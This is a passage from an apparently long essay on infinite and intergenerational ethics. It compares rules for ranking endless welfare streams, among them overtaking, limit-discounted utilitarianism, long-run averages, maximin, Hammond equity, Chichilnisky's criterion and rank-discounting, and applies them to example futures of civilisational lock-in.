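In 2003, Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured that nobody could describe such a ranking explicitly, even with a weaker Pareto condition. William Zame and Luc Lauwers confirmed this in different ways. Lauwers (2010) showed that any complete ranking with both properties would yield a "non-Ramsey" collection of infinite sets of whole numbers, meaning that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets inside the collection and others outside it. Mathematicians can't construct such a collection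 explicitly, so they can't construct the ranking explicitly either.

Zame used sets too irregular to have a well-defined size in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007). He concludes that the axioms behind almost all of formal economics do not settle whether a complete ranking with both properties exists. In a correction with the same title, Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample to the paper's first theorem, but they say the other results, which form its core, are unaffected. These include the fourth theorem, which Jonsson and Voorneveld cite for the dependence on the axiom of choice.

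The existence theorem therefore gives people who are choosing between lock-ins no way to look up how Cycle compares with Early.

### What weaker Pareto conditions allow

Another response is to weaken Strong Pareto. If one stream is never worse than another, a weaker condition might require us to rank the first higher only if it is better in many periods, not just one. The table combines results from Dubey and colleagues and from Dubey and Laguzzi.

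| A stream that is never worse must rank higher if it is better in … | Welfare levels for which a score with anonymity exists |
|---|---|
| at least one period (Strong Pareto) | None, if there are two or more levels |
| infinitely many periods | None, if there are two or more levels |
| a share of the periods so far that keeps returning above some positive fraction | None, if there are two or more levels |
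| a share of the periods so far that eventually stays above some positive fraction | Any finite number of levels |
| a share of the periods so far that approaches 100% | Any finite number of levels |
| all but finitely many periods | Any set with no subset ordered like the integers |
| every period | Any set with no subset ordered like the integers |

For example, if welfare had only finitely many levels, a score could increase when every 0 in Cycle becomes 1, because that improves half of all periods.

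The row for "all but finitely many periods" comes from the score that Dubey and Laguzzi constructed, described in the first section. Their restriction on welfare levels is necessary as well as sufficient for such a score. Earlier work had found the same restriction for improvements in every period, so their stronger condition doesn't restrict the levels any further. They also show that for all other sets of levels, no complete ranking that meets their condition and anonymity can be explicitly described. So whenever such a ranking can be written down, a score can be too.

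The counting method ranks Early first among the five futures, Reflect second and Growth third, while Cycle and Short tie for last because both have infinitely many zeros. Reflect loses to Early because Reflect has ten periods at 2 and Early has none. Reflect would still lose if it gave a million in every later period. The theorem shows what is logically possible, but its score is a poor substitute for running totals because it ignores the size of gains.

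### Whether the order of periods should count

The overtaking rule treats any two periods alike, but its rankings can still depend on dates. It ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, … because the first stream's running total alternates between being 1 ahead and being level. Several economists, including Lauwers, Fleurbaey and Michel, regard this as a remaining form of time preference. They favour versions of anonymity that allow some infinite rearrangements, which would make the two streams equally good.

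Calling 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … equally good violates either Strong Pareto or stationarity, by the argument given earlier for 12, 0, 12, 0, …. The same two conditions also rule out ranking 0, 1, 0, 1, … higher. Suppose 0, 1, 0, 1, … were at least as good as 1, 0, 1, 0, …. By stationarity, we could put a 0 in front of both, so 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, … would be at least as good as 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and therefore at least as good as 1, 0, 1, 0, …. This violates Strong Pareto, because 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, … is worse than 1, 0, 1, 0, … in the first period and the same in every other. Anyone who accepts both conditions must either rank 1, 0, 1, 0, … higher, as the overtaking rule does, or leave the two streams unranked, as the Basu–Mitra rule does.

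In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, the philosophers Jeremy Goodman and Harvey Lederman defend permutation invariance, which leads to the second answer. This principle requires that the ranking of two streams stay the same when both are rearranged in the same way. It is weaker than strong anonymity, since it allows a stream to be better than its own rearrangement, and it is compatible with Strong Pareto. (Goodman and Lederman use "catching up" for the rule that Jonsson and Voorneveld call overtaking.)

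But permutation invariance and Strong Pareto together rule out a complete ranking, a result that Goodman and Lederman credit to the philosopher Amanda Askell. Swapping periods 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on turns 1, 0, 1, 0, … into 0, 1, 0, 1, … and vice versa. If either stream were better than the other, permutation invariance would imply that it was also worse, which is a contradiction.

Suppose instead that the two streams were equally good. A third stream, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, …, is worse than 1, 0, 1, 0, … by Strong Pareto, so it would also be worse than 0, 1, 0, 1, …. But the third stream and 0, 1, 0, 1, … each have infinitely many 1s and never have one in the same period, so another rearrangement swaps them and reverses that ranking too. The only consistent option is to leave the two alternating streams unranked.

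Goodman and Lederman then ask how much a rule of this kind can compare. Their main theorem covers streams that each use finitely many welfare levels, which includes every example future except Growth. It adds a condition they call quasi-independence, which requires that if *u* is at least as good as *v*, this remains true after we average each of them, period by period and in the same proportions, with the same third stream. They prove that, among all rankings that satisfy quasi-independence, Strong Pareto and permutation invariance, one makes every comparison that any of the others makes. For these streams, that ranking is the same as the Basu–Mitra rule. Anyone who accepts the three conditions therefore cannot rank any two of these streams that the Basu–Mitra rule leaves unranked.

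Quasi-independence is the easiest of the three to doubt, and Goodman and Lederman acknowledge that it excludes some egalitarian views. It is unnecessary if there are only two welfare levels. With three levels, dropping it allows more comparisons. For example, we could rank 2, 0, 2, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, … because every gain is larger than every loss.

The disagreement about order matters more for Reflect and Cycle than for the alternating streams. The overtaking rule ranks Reflect higher, and Reflect's lead eventually grows without limit. The three conditions rule out this ranking. After the first ten periods, Cycle is ahead by 5 in each good period and behind by 7 in each bad one. If we count the same periods in a different order, with two good ones for every bad one, Cycle gains 3 in each group of three, and its lead grows without limit instead.

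Goodman and Lederman give two reasons not to rely on the order of time. One is Ramsey's idea that people should count equally whenever they live. The other is that a single generation might contain infinitely many people, who have no natural order. The second reason does not apply to a welfare stream, where each period has a finite total. Brock's argument can be used to reply to the first. If civilisation ends at some unknown date, it will have lived through every period up to that date, not a selection with two of Cycle's good periods for every bad one. If it ends in period 54 or later, Reflect will be ahead of Cycle. Using the order of time this way does not assume that earlier welfare matters more, so the overtaking rule's extra verdicts seem worth having for futures that unfold period by period. The reply does not extend to infinitely many people spread across an infinite space, because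 they have no such order.

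## Long-run averages and vanishing discount rates

Running totals can't rank Cycle against Early, because Cycle's lead switches between 4 and −2 forever. We could instead compare endless streams more simply, by their long-run averages. Cycle and Early both average 6 per period.

### The average-reward rule

To find a stream's long-run average, we divide its running total by the number of periods so far and see what value the result approaches. Reflect averages 6.5 over the first 100 periods and 6.95 over the first 1,000, approaching 7. The average-reward rule ranks streams from highest long-run average to lowest. Reflect comes first with 7, Early and Cycle tie at 6, and Short comes last with 0. Growth has no finite average. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (Jonsson, 2022) describes the average-reward rule as the most studied rule for repeated decisions without discounting.

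The long-run average is flawed because no finite stretch of gain or loss affects it. Short's 5,000 units, divided by ever more periods, shrink toward zero, so Short ties with a future in which nobody ever lives. Reflect would tie with a version of itself in which each of the first million periods was worth −100. Even an improvement in every period can leave the average unchanged. The stream 7, 6½, 6⅓, 6¼, … is better than Early in every period, and its lead in total value grows without limit, but both have a long-run average of 6.

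This matters for lock-in because people will often have to choose between different ways of reaching the same permanent outcome. If one plan leads to a permanent constitution peacefully and another leads to the same constitution after a century of war, the average-reward rule ranks them as equally good.

### Letting the discount vanish

Jonsson and Voorneveld found a way to give every period equal weight without throwing away finite gains. They discount the differences between two streams, add them up, and then see what happens to the sum as the discount disappears. Under their rule, limit-discounted utilitarianism, *u* is at least as good as *v* if the lower limit of

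(*u*₁ − *v*₁) + δ(*u*₂ − *v*₂) + δ²(*u*₃ − *v*₃) + …

is zero or more as δ approaches one from below.

For Cycle against Early, this sum is (4 − 2δ)/(1 + δ), as we saw in the section on discounting. It is about 1.16 when δ is 0.9 and about 1.02 when δ is 0.99. It approaches 1 as δ approaches 1, so Cycle is better by 1. The average of 4 and −2, the two values of Cycle's lead, is also 1. Georg Frobenius proved in 1880 that the two methods agree whenever the running totals have a long-run average.

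We can now also rank the versions of Cycle that start with another number *x*. Their discounted lead over Early approaches *x* − 9, so the version that starts with 11 is better than Early by 2 and the one that starts with 7 is worse by 2. The overtaking rule ranked neither against Early, so planners who followed it could end up swapping the better version for the worse one.

As the discount rate approaches zero, Reflect's discounted lead over Early grows without limit, and so does Early's lead over Short. The four bounded futures therefore rank in the order Reflect, Cycle, Early, Short, with no gaps or ties.

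The order of the two steps matters. If we multiplied the discounted sum by 1 − δ before taking the limit, we would get the difference between the two long-run averages. Cycle's lead of 1 would shrink to zero, and the method would reduce to the average-reward rule.

Even people who expect civilisation to end have a reason to care about this limit. If the hazard is constant, the discounted sum is Cycle's expected lead at extinction. A planner who thinks the end is remote, and has no idea whether it will come after an odd or an even number of periods, should expect a lead of about 1. The planner may also be unsure how small the hazard is. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that this uncertainty can make the expected length of the future infinite, even for someone certain that the hazard is constant. A planner in that position can use a ranking that holds for every hazard that is small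 enough.

*Evaluating the Infinite* also mentions avoiding discounting altogether by adding up welfare in the hyperreals, a number system that contains infinite numbers. Over an infinite number ω of periods, Early totals 6ω and Reflect totals 7ω − 50, so Reflect is better. But Cycle totals 6ω + 4 if ω is odd and 6ω − 2 if it is even, so Cycle is better than Early only if ω is odd, and nothing about the two futures determines whether it is.

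### Whether the rule ignores the distant future

Limit-discounted utilitarianism doesn't make remote periods count for almost nothing, as ordinary discounting does. A reader objected that it does in a comment on *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, an online essay about the rule. If everything after some date added up to almost nothing, one future could be far better than another from then on and still rank lower because it was very slightly worse before.

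The objection is correct for any single discount factor, but the date moves further away as the discount shrinks, and in the limit there is no such date. The earlier example had a million periods at 2 followed by 6.01 forever. That future ranks below Early at a discount of one in a million per period, but above it at every discount smaller than about one in 400 million. Limit-discounted utilitarianism therefore ranks it above Early. The essay's author accepted the objection at first, but withdrew the concession after Jonsson explained the mistake.

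A better objection, which applies to the overtaking rule as well, is that any permanent gain in the long-run average outweighs any finite loss.

### What a delay costs

Jonsson and Voorneveld show that three conditions lead to their rule. The first is Strong Pareto, and the second is additivity, which means that adding the same stream to both *u* and *v* does not change their ranking, so the ranking depends only on their difference. The third is the compensation principle, which means that postponing a stream by one period and filling the gap with its long-run average gives a stream exactly as good as the original. Together, these conditions determine the ranking of any two bounded streams whose difference has a finite sum or eventually repeats, which includes every pair among Early, Reflect, Cycle and Short.

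Postponing Early by one period and putting a 6 in the gap gives Early again. If the gap contains 0 instead, the postponed version stays 6 behind the original in total. Postponing Reflect in the same way leaves it 7 behind, although its first period is worth only 2. It falls 2 behind in the first period, stays 2 behind for the next nine, and falls another 5 behind in the eleventh, when the original has reached 7 and the postponed version is still at 2. Postponing Short doesn't change its total, since all 5,000 units still arrive.

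The principle is less obvious for a stream that alternates. Let *w* be 12, 0, 12, 0, … and suppose that some amount *c* makes up for postponing it, so that *c* followed by *w* is as good as *w*. By stationarity, we can put another *c* in front of both, so *c*, *c* followed by *w* is as good as *c* followed by *w*, and therefore as good as *w*. Since *w* is itself 12, 0 followed by *w*, the two streams are the same after the first two terms. Strong Pareto, anonymity and additivity require us to compare such streams by adding up the differences, so 2*c* must equal 12 and *c* is 6, the average of *w*.

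Jonsson and Voorneveld prove the same for every stream that eventually repeats. For these streams, the compensation principle adds to the other conditions the claim that some amount makes up for the delay. Goodman and Lederman's conditions rule this out. The Basu–Mitra rule does not rank *w* against its postponed version for any *c* between 0 and 12.

Anyone who accepts the principle can rank Cycle against Early without mentioning discounting. Cycle's cumulative lead over Early is itself a stream, 4, −2, 4, −2, …, and postponing it by one period gives 0, 4, −2, 4, …. Subtracting the postponed stream from the original gives 4, −6, 6, −6, …, which is exactly Cycle minus Early. By additivity, Cycle is better than Early if the stream of leads is better than its postponed version. Under the principle, postponing the stream lowers its value by its long-run average, which is 1, so Cycle is better.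 The same argument works for any two streams whose cumulative lead stays within fixed limits and has a long-run average.

Limit-discounted utilitarianism also satisfies anonymity, stationarity and the relaxed version of Brock's condition. The catching-up rule satisfies all of these too and fails only the compensation principle. Whenever the catching-up rule ranks one stream at least as high as another, limit-discounted utilitarianism does too, but limit-discounted utilitarianism sometimes ranks two streams as equal when the catching-up rule prefers one. For example, a stream with a 1 in periods 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on and 0 elsewhere is repeatedly ahead of its postponed version by 1 for a single period and then level again. The catching-up rule therefore ranks it higher. But the periods in which it is ahead become so rare that its average lead is zero, so limit-discounted utilitarianism ranks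 the two as equal, which seems only a minor drawback.

Some bounded streams remain unranked, as the impossibility results require. Suppose one future's cumulative lead over another is 0 in periods 1, 2–3, 6–11, 24–47, 120–239 and so on, and 1 at all other times. As the discount rate approaches zero, the discounted lead keeps moving between ¾ and 1 without converging. If we give the other future an extra 0.9 in its first period, the rule can't rank the two.

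### Lock-in as a Markov decision process

How often would people who are deciding about a lock-in run into a pair like that? Jonsson gives a partial answer for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. In each period, somebody observes the state of the world and picks an action. The state and action together determine how much welfare the period brings and the odds of moving to each state next. A fixed policy prescribes the same action whenever the same state comes up. (Mathematicians call this a stationary policy, which has nothing to do with the stationarity of a ranking.)

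In such a model, lock-in is a group of states that people never leave once they enter it, either because no action leads out or because their policy never picks the action that does. The second kind covers MacAskill's rulers who never choose to change their society. Cycle also ends in lock-in, since society alternates forever between boom and bust. Now suppose people begin in a state of deliberation. They can fix their present institutions, which gives 6 in this period and every later one. Or they can deliberate, which gives 2 in this period and a 10% chance of moving to better institutions that give 7 per period and also last forever.

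### Why any two fixed policies can be ranked

Jonsson begins with the expected welfare that a fixed policy gives in each period. The chance that deliberation is still going on in period *t* is 0.9 to the power *t* − 1, so a policy of always deliberating gives 2 in the first period, 2.5 in the second, 2.95 in the third and so on, approaching 7. The shortfalls from 7 are 5, 4.5, 4.05, …, and they add up to 50, as they do for Reflect.

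Every fixed policy in a finite model gives a stream of this sort, made up of a repeating pattern and a part with a finite sum. The chance of still being outside all the closed groups shrinks at least as fast as a geometric series, so the welfare that depends on it adds up to a finite amount. Inside a closed group, expected welfare settles equally fast into a constant or a cycle. (The proof uses the Perron–Frobenius theorem about matrices of non-negative numbers.)

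If two such policies have repeating patterns with different averages, the policy with the higher average is better because its lead eventually grows without limit. If the averages are equal, the differences between the patterns cancel out over any stretch that contains a whole number of cycles of both, so their contribution to the lead repeats. The contribution of the other parts approaches a fixed number. The lead therefore settles into a repeating pattern, and the sign of that pattern's average determines which policy is better.

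So the rule ranks streams by their long-run averages first and uses the transition value only to break ties. A stream's transition value is its average lead over a constant stream set at the first stream's long-run average.

| Future | Long-run average | Transition value |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect | 7 | −50 |
| Cycle | 6 | 1 |
| Early | 6 | 0 |
| Short | 0 | 5,000 |

The long-run average takes strict priority over the transition value. Suppose deliberation has an 80% chance of ending in the better institutions and otherwise ends in a permanent state worth 2. Its long-run average is then 6, the same as for fixing institutions at once. Its transition value is −40, so fixing them at once is better. If the chance of success rises to 81%, the average becomes 6.05, and deliberation is better even if the hard years are a thousand times worse. These comparisons use only expected welfare, so, as Jonsson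 acknowledges, they cannot reflect risk aversion.

Operations researchers had developed rules like this long before. David Blackwell introduced one in 1962 that compares policies as the discount rate approaches zero, and proved that some fixed policy is always best under it. In 1966, Arthur Veinott introduced average overtaking, under which *u* is at least as good as *v* if the lower limit of *u*'s average lead over *v* is zero or more. Limit-discounted utilitarianism can compare some pairs that average overtaking can't, but in finite models the two rules select the same best policies.

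Jonsson's first theorem shows that there is little choice of rule. If a ranking satisfies Strong Pareto, anonymity, stationarity, additivity and the relaxed version of Brock's condition, then any fixed policy that it ranks at least as high as every other fixed policy is also best under average overtaking. A rival rule that meets these conditions may not yield a best policy, as sometimes happens with the overtaking rule.

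Two more theorems give conditions under which a ranking must agree with average overtaking about every pair of fixed policies, which also guarantees that a best fixed policy exists. One adds a continuity condition to the five above and requires the ranking to compare every such pair. Jonsson concedes that these additions were "motivated by necessity" and have no particular ethical appeal. The other theorem is more persuasive because it assumes only Strong Pareto, additivity and the compensation principle.

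A fourth theorem drops the assumption of finitely many states and uses a version of the compensation principle for streams that may have no average. It shows that a policy that is best under average overtaking is best under every ranking that meets the conditions, but it does not guarantee that such a policy exists. Jonsson also leaves open whether the first theorem holds in finite models when policies can change with the date.

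### Whether this covers every practical choice

*Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* argues that streams from Markov decision processes are plausibly the only ones a decision-maker needs to compare. A person can be in only finitely many states in any stretch of time, perhaps because a brain has finitely many neurons. The essay also raises the possibility that physics lets only finitely many things affect us in a finite time.

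The argument from neurons is weak, because a state in the model has to include everything that affects later welfare and odds, most of which is outside anybody's brain. A civilisation whose hazard falls every period is in a new state every period, so no model with finitely many states describes it exactly. In the earlier example where the chance of surviving to period *k* is 1/*k*, Early has expected welfare of 6/*k* in that period. Its long-run average is 0 and its expected total is infinite, so it has no finite transition value. Limit-discounted utilitarianism still ranks it above Short, but we can no longer summarise each future with two numbers. Swings that last longer and longer, like those in the unranked example, also require infinitely many states.

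Having finitely many states is not enough either. The comparison works because the policies are fixed, meaning that they don't change with the date. In a model with one state and two actions, worth 0 and 1, someone who can choose by the date can produce any sequence of 0s and 1s, and no rule that we can write down ranks all of these while satisfying Strong Pareto and anonymity. Someone who wants the best plan loses little by considering only fixed policies, since Blackwell's best fixed policy is at least as good as every other plan, including those that change with the date. The restriction is a bigger problem for someone who must choose between two plans that are both far from the best.

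The essay's main worry is that the model's payoffs are fixed. We might learn that insects are more conscious than we thought, which would change how much welfare we assign to many states. We can build some discoveries into the model by treating the same institutions as two states, one in which insects turn out to matter and one in which they don't. But we can only do this for discoveries we can list in advance, and people who favour a long reflection hope it will reveal goods nobody has yet thought of.

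The essay also admits that the whole model may be wrong. No finite model can contain a future like Growth, because finitely many payoffs have a largest one. If we give such a future any probability, even a small one, it may determine the whole comparison. And people often can't observe which state they are in, which makes the best policy harder to find and raises the problem of waiting forever for more evidence.

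Jonsson's theorems therefore cover less than was hoped in the essay. They do cover the simplest form of the choice between Early and Reflect, where there are only a few possible institutions and the odds of reaching each are known. They also show that no cycle of any fixed length can make two fixed policies impossible to compare, which removes one worry about that choice.

### A case for the average alone

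No rule that satisfies Strong Pareto and anonymity is continuous, and the ones we can write down are also incomplete. Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, argues that continuity and completeness are appealing in themselves, and perhaps essential in economic applications, so it would be better to weaken Strong Pareto. The Cesàro average is another name for the long-run average. Nakamura's substitute, uniform Pareto, ranks one stream above another if it is better in every period by at least some fixed amount.

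Nakamura then proves that ranking by long-run average is the only complete ranking of the bounded streams with a long-run average that satisfies uniform Pareto, anonymity, continuity, a weak form of additivity and mean consistency. Under the weak form of additivity, adding the same amount to both streams in the same period does not change their ranking. To apply mean consistency, we replace everything after a cutoff date in two streams, *u* and *v*, with each stream's own average up to that date. If the modified *u* is at least as good as the modified *v* for every late enough cutoff, then the original *u* must be at least as good as the original *v*.

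The proof uses anonymity and the weak form of additivity to move welfare from one period to another without making a stream better or worse. If *u* has the higher average up to the cut-off, we can rearrange the welfare in the shortened *v* until it is lower than the shortened *u* by the same amount in every period. Uniform Pareto then ranks *u* higher, mean consistency extends the result to the complete streams, and continuity handles ties.

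Mean consistency resembles Brock's condition, but Brock filled the rest of both streams with zeros. Nakamura explains that this would not work here because, under the average-reward rule, two streams that are the same from some date onwards always tie. Every pair would then pass the test in both directions, so all streams would have to be equally good.

This gives the average-reward rule a better justification than convenience, but it does not remove the fault. Uniform Pareto does not require us to prefer 7, 6½, 6⅓, 6¼, … to a constant 6, because the improvement shrinks toward zero, and the average-reward rule ranks them as equal. The rule would also make us indifferent between the peaceful and the violent route to the same constitution, which seems a serious drawback in a decision about lock-in. Limit-discounted utilitarianism already ranks every pair of fixed policies in a finite model,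 so there the average-reward rule adds continuity but no completeness.

Completeness is an advantage for streams outside such models, including those with no long-run average. Suppose booms worth 12 per period alternate with busts worth 0, and each lasts twice as long as the one before. If the first boom lasts one period, the average so far rises to about 8 by the end of each later boom and falls to about 4 by the end of each bust, so it never settles. Limit-discounted utilitarianism does not rank this future against Early.

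Nakamura extends the average to all bounded streams and gives several explicit scores that satisfy the conditions. One assigns this future a 4 and another an 8, so the first ranks it below Early and the second above. Requiring full additivity leaves only scores between the lower and upper limits of the average so far, which for this future still allows anything from 4 to 8. Nakamura's proof that such additive scores exist uses the axiom of choice, and whether anyone could construct one without it is an open question.

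## Priority for the worst periods or for the distant future

The rules that add up or average welfare rank Reflect above Early unless they discount steeply. But the people who gain from Reflect's hard years don't live through them, and would have had 6 anyway. The philosopher John Rawls complained that utilitarianism may require poorer generations to make heavy sacrifices for much richer ones. Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, quote him alongside calculations by the economist James Mirrlees, who found that weighing all generations equally could require people today to save up to half their net income.

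### Maximin

Maximin ranks streams by their worst period. (If welfare keeps falling towards some level without reaching it, that level counts as the worst.) Early comes first with 6, followed by Reflect with 2 and Growth with 1. Cycle and Short tie for last with 0.

Reflect would still lose if its hard years were a single period at 5.99, however large the later gains. Maximin therefore forbids any sacrifice that leaves a generation worse off than everyone could have been without it. It allows, and sometimes requires, sacrifices by people who would still be better off than others. If the people in Short could give up half their welfare to leave everyone after them at 1, maximin would require it.

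Chichilnisky (1996) objects in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* that maximin treats two streams as equally good whenever their worst periods are equal, even if infinitely many generations are better off in one of them. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst periods, then the third-worst, and so on. It would count Reflect as better if its 7s became 8s, but those 8s still could not make up for the 2s. The economist Geir Asheim warns that leximin may perpetuate poverty by preventing development. For example, it ranks 1 for ever above a stream that starts at 0.9 and then grows without limit.

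A defender can reply that maximin permits investments that repay the generation making them, and if a period is a century long, many do. The defender can add that although maximin neglects large gains, the people who would get 7 under Reflect already get 6 under Early, so they have less to complain about than people who are pushed down to 2. This is a reasonable defence of Early against Reflect, where each early generation loses 4, but it is much less convincing in a case where one generation would lose 0.01.

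### Hammond equity

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond proposed a condition, known as Hammond equity, that leads to similar results without mentioning the worst period. As Dubey and Laguzzi (2021) explain in *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams*, it applies when two streams differ in only two periods, and the same one of those periods is worse off in both streams. The stream that is better for that period must then be at least as good overall. So 2.01, 3, 6, 6, … is at least as good as 2, 1,000, 6, 6, …, although one period gains 0.01 and the other loses 997.

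Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers introduced a stricter version in 1977 that requires the first stream to be better. They called it an "extremist equity axiom". The older Pigou–Dalton principle is more moderate because it applies only when the poorer period gains exactly as much as the richer one loses.

Hammond equity concerns only two periods at a time, but we can apply it repeatedly. Suppose the future lasts a million and ten periods. Starting from Reflect, we raise the first period by 0.000003 and lower one later period from 7 to 6. By Hammond equity, the result is at least as good. After a million such steps, the first period has risen from 2 to 5 and all the later 7s have become 6s. Raising the first ten periods to 6 then gives Early, which is better by Strong Pareto.

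The same steps work for any finite horizon if the increases are small enough. The relaxed version of Brock's condition then implies that Early is at least as good as Reflect when the future is endless. The overtaking rule also satisfies Brock's condition, but it ranks Reflect higher. Supporters of the overtaking rule and supporters of Hammond's condition would therefore disagree about this choice even if everyone knew when the future would end.

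Priority for the worse off can favour later generations. Zuber and Asheim discuss a variant called Hammond equity for the future, which applies when the first generation is richer than all the others. It implies that a stream of 50 followed by 5.01 for ever is at least as good as a stream of 100 followed by 5 for ever. Maximin gives the same result, but discounting at 5% per period ranks the second stream higher.

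Hammond equity also makes it harder to score streams. Dubey and Laguzzi report a proof by José Alcantud and María García-Sanz that no score can satisfy both Hammond equity and Strong Pareto if there are four or more levels of welfare. This result does not depend on anonymity.

### Chichilnisky's two conditions

To avoid neglecting either the present or the distant future, Graciela Chichilnisky proposed that neither should always decide which stream is better.

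- No dictatorship of the present: a ranking breaks this condition if, whenever one stream is better than another, there is a date after which nothing that happens could reverse the verdict.
- No dictatorship of the future: a ranking breaks this condition if, whenever one stream is better than another, changing any finite number of early periods could not reverse the verdict.

Ordinary discounting breaks the first condition if welfare is bounded. Suppose welfare is always between 0 and 12 and the discount factor is 0.95. Early beats Reflect, and after 47 periods its lead is too large for anything later to overturn. Long-run averages break the second condition.

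Chichilnisky (1997), in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, meets both by adding a discounted total to a term for the distant future. If we scale the weights to sum to one and give the distant term a weight of θ, a stream is worth

(1 − θ)(1 − δ)(*u*₁ + δ*u*₂ + δ²*u*₃ + …) + θ × (the level that welfare approaches)

Chichilnisky also proves a converse, that a ranking must have this general form if it satisfies her two conditions, has a continuous score that rises when any generation gains, and trades welfare between any two generations at a fixed rate. The weights in the first part need not shrink at a constant rate, but their sum must be finite. The second part must not change when welfare changes in only finitely many periods.

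The table uses a discount factor of 0.95.

| Future | Discounted part | Distant part | Score if θ = 0.4 | Score if θ = 0.6 | Score if θ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reflect | 4.99 | 7 | 5.80 | 6.20 | 6.90 |
| Cycle | 6.05 | 6 | 6.03 | 6.02 | 6.003 |
| Short | 92.3 | 0 | 55.4 | 36.9 | 4.62 |

Reflect beats Early only if θ, the weight on the distant future, is above about 0.502, and it beats Short only if θ is above about 0.926. The two conditions themselves hold for any θ between 0 and 1, so they guarantee the distant future some influence but don't determine how much.

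Growth is missing from the table because Chichilnisky assumes that welfare is bounded. Cycle is hard to evaluate because its welfare never approaches any level. Chichilnisky uses a theorem which guarantees that the distant term can be extended to such streams, but the theorem does not determine which extension to use. The table uses Cycle's long-run average of 6, but other extensions would give it anything from 0 to 12.

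Chichilnisky presents the criterion as a way to allow trade-offs between present and future. In one of her examples, an economy can't function without trees, which will eventually die out unless people limit felling during an initial period. For any discount factor, if that period is long enough and the extinction remote enough, the discounted total favours letting the forest disappear. If the distant term is large enough, the criterion favours saving it. The example resembles an early lock-in because early choices determine how good all the distant periods are.

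### Why there may be no best plan

Suppose people can live at 6 for as long as they like before going through ten hard periods at 2, after which they live at 7 for ever. Let θ be 0.6 and the discount factor 0.95. Starting at once scores 6.20, waiting ten periods scores 6.36 and waiting fifty scores 6.57. The distant part is 7 no matter when they start, and each delay makes the hard periods count for less. The scores approach 6.6 as the wait gets longer, but no plan reaches it, since never starting scores only 6. As in Hutter's example of an agent that doesn't discount, waiting one more period is always better.

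The same problem arises in economic models. With a constant discount factor, no plan for using a renewable resource maximises Chichilnisky's criterion. *Sustainable exploitation of a natural resource* (Figuieres and Tidball, 2012) proposes considering only mixtures of the plan that is best under discounting and a plan that leads to the highest welfare the resource can support permanently. A best mixture exists under fairly weak conditions, so planners have one they can choose, although they may know of better plans that are not such mixtures.

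Chichilnisky's own answer is to let the discount rate fall towards zero with distance. In her model of a renewable resource, a best plan exists only if the rate falls this way. A falling rate also works in the example of the hard years. If we give period *t* a weight of 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) in the discounted part, the best plan is to wait 84 periods and then start. Ten consecutive periods that far away have little weight compared with everything after them, so further delay loses more than it gains. Chichilnisky cites evidence that people discount this way, at about 15% a year over spans of up to five years but about 2% a year over a century. She calls the evidence tentative, and it describes how people choose, which may not be how they should choose.

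People might not carry out the plan even then. After 84 periods, anyone who applied the same criterion afresh would want to wait another 84. With a constant discount rate, each generation would also prefer that a later one go through the hard years. If θ is 0.4 and people must choose now, Early ranks above Reflect. But if both futures begin with the same ten periods, Reflect ranks above Early, because the discounted part of what follows has lost 40% of its weight and the distant part has lost none.

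Asheim and Ekeland (2014), in *Generations playing a Chichilnisky game*, therefore give up looking for a best plan and ask what would happen if each generation made its own choice, knowing that later generations would do the same. In their model, if the economy starts with little capital, the only equilibrium is the plan that discounting alone would select, so the concern for the distant future has no effect. If the economy starts with a lot of capital, that concern may lead people to conserve more.

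### Discounting by rank

Zuber and Asheim keep the discount factor but apply it to a period's position from worst to best. The date of a period then makes no difference. If *u*₍₁₎ is the worst period, *u*₍₂₎ the second worst and so on, the stream is worth

(1 − β)(*u*₍₁₎ + β*u*₍₂₎ + β²*u*₍₃₎ + …)

Their version first applies a function to each generation's consumption, which can add further aversion to inequality. Here we can use the welfare numbers directly.

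The periods in Early and Reflect already run from worst to best, so each has the same score as under ordinary discounting. Reflect again wins only if the discount factor is above about 0.978.

The two rules differ when bad periods come late. Ordinary discounting at 3% ranked a stream of 20 for ten periods, then 2 forever, above Early. Under rank-discounting that stream scores only 2, because periods are ordered from worst to best and infinitely many 2s come before the first 20. Rank-discounting gives priority to people who are badly off, whenever they live.

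Cycle also has infinitely many bad periods, so we can't put all its periods in order. Zuber and Asheim extend the rule to such streams by starting with the lower limit of welfare, which is the lowest level that welfare keeps returning to or close to. They then subtract the rank-discounted shortfalls of any periods below that level. Cycle keeps returning to 0 and never goes below it, so it scores 0. Short also scores 0, as does a future in which nobody ever lives.

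Zuber and Asheim defend the rule by restricting Koopmans's conditions to streams that never decline. They suggest that someone might accept that 1, 4, 5, 5, 5, … is better than 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, …, but deny that 1, 4, 2, 2, 2, … is better than 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, …. In both pairs, choosing the first stream over the second takes 1 from the first generation and gives 2 to the second generation. But in the first pair this leaves the second generation worse off than everyone after it, while in the second pair it makes that generation the best off. Koopmans's original conditions require the same answer in both cases.

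The rule allows a poor generation to make sacrifices to invest if β is high enough. In a standard growth model, Zuber and Asheim find that a society stops growing and keeps consumption constant once it has enough capital, and that it stops sooner if it is more averse to inequality. Their rule can also favour later generations if climate change will make them poorer than people today. The discount rate then becomes negative, and the rule supports strong action. If they will be richer anyway, greater aversion to inequality supports cutting emissions more gradually.

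The charge that the rule neglects large gains is harder to answer. Raising every 12 in Cycle to 1,000 would not change its score. Some neglect of this kind is unavoidable for anyone who accepts strong anonymity, as Zuber and Asheim do. They show this with two streams:

1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 4/5, …

1/4, 1/3, 1/5, 2/3, 1/6, 3/4, …

The first is better in every period, but both contain the same numbers, so strong anonymity makes them equally good. Zuber and Asheim reply that their rule satisfies Strong Pareto for streams whose periods can be put in order from worst to best. That covers Early and Reflect, but it doesn't protect the people in Cycle's booms.

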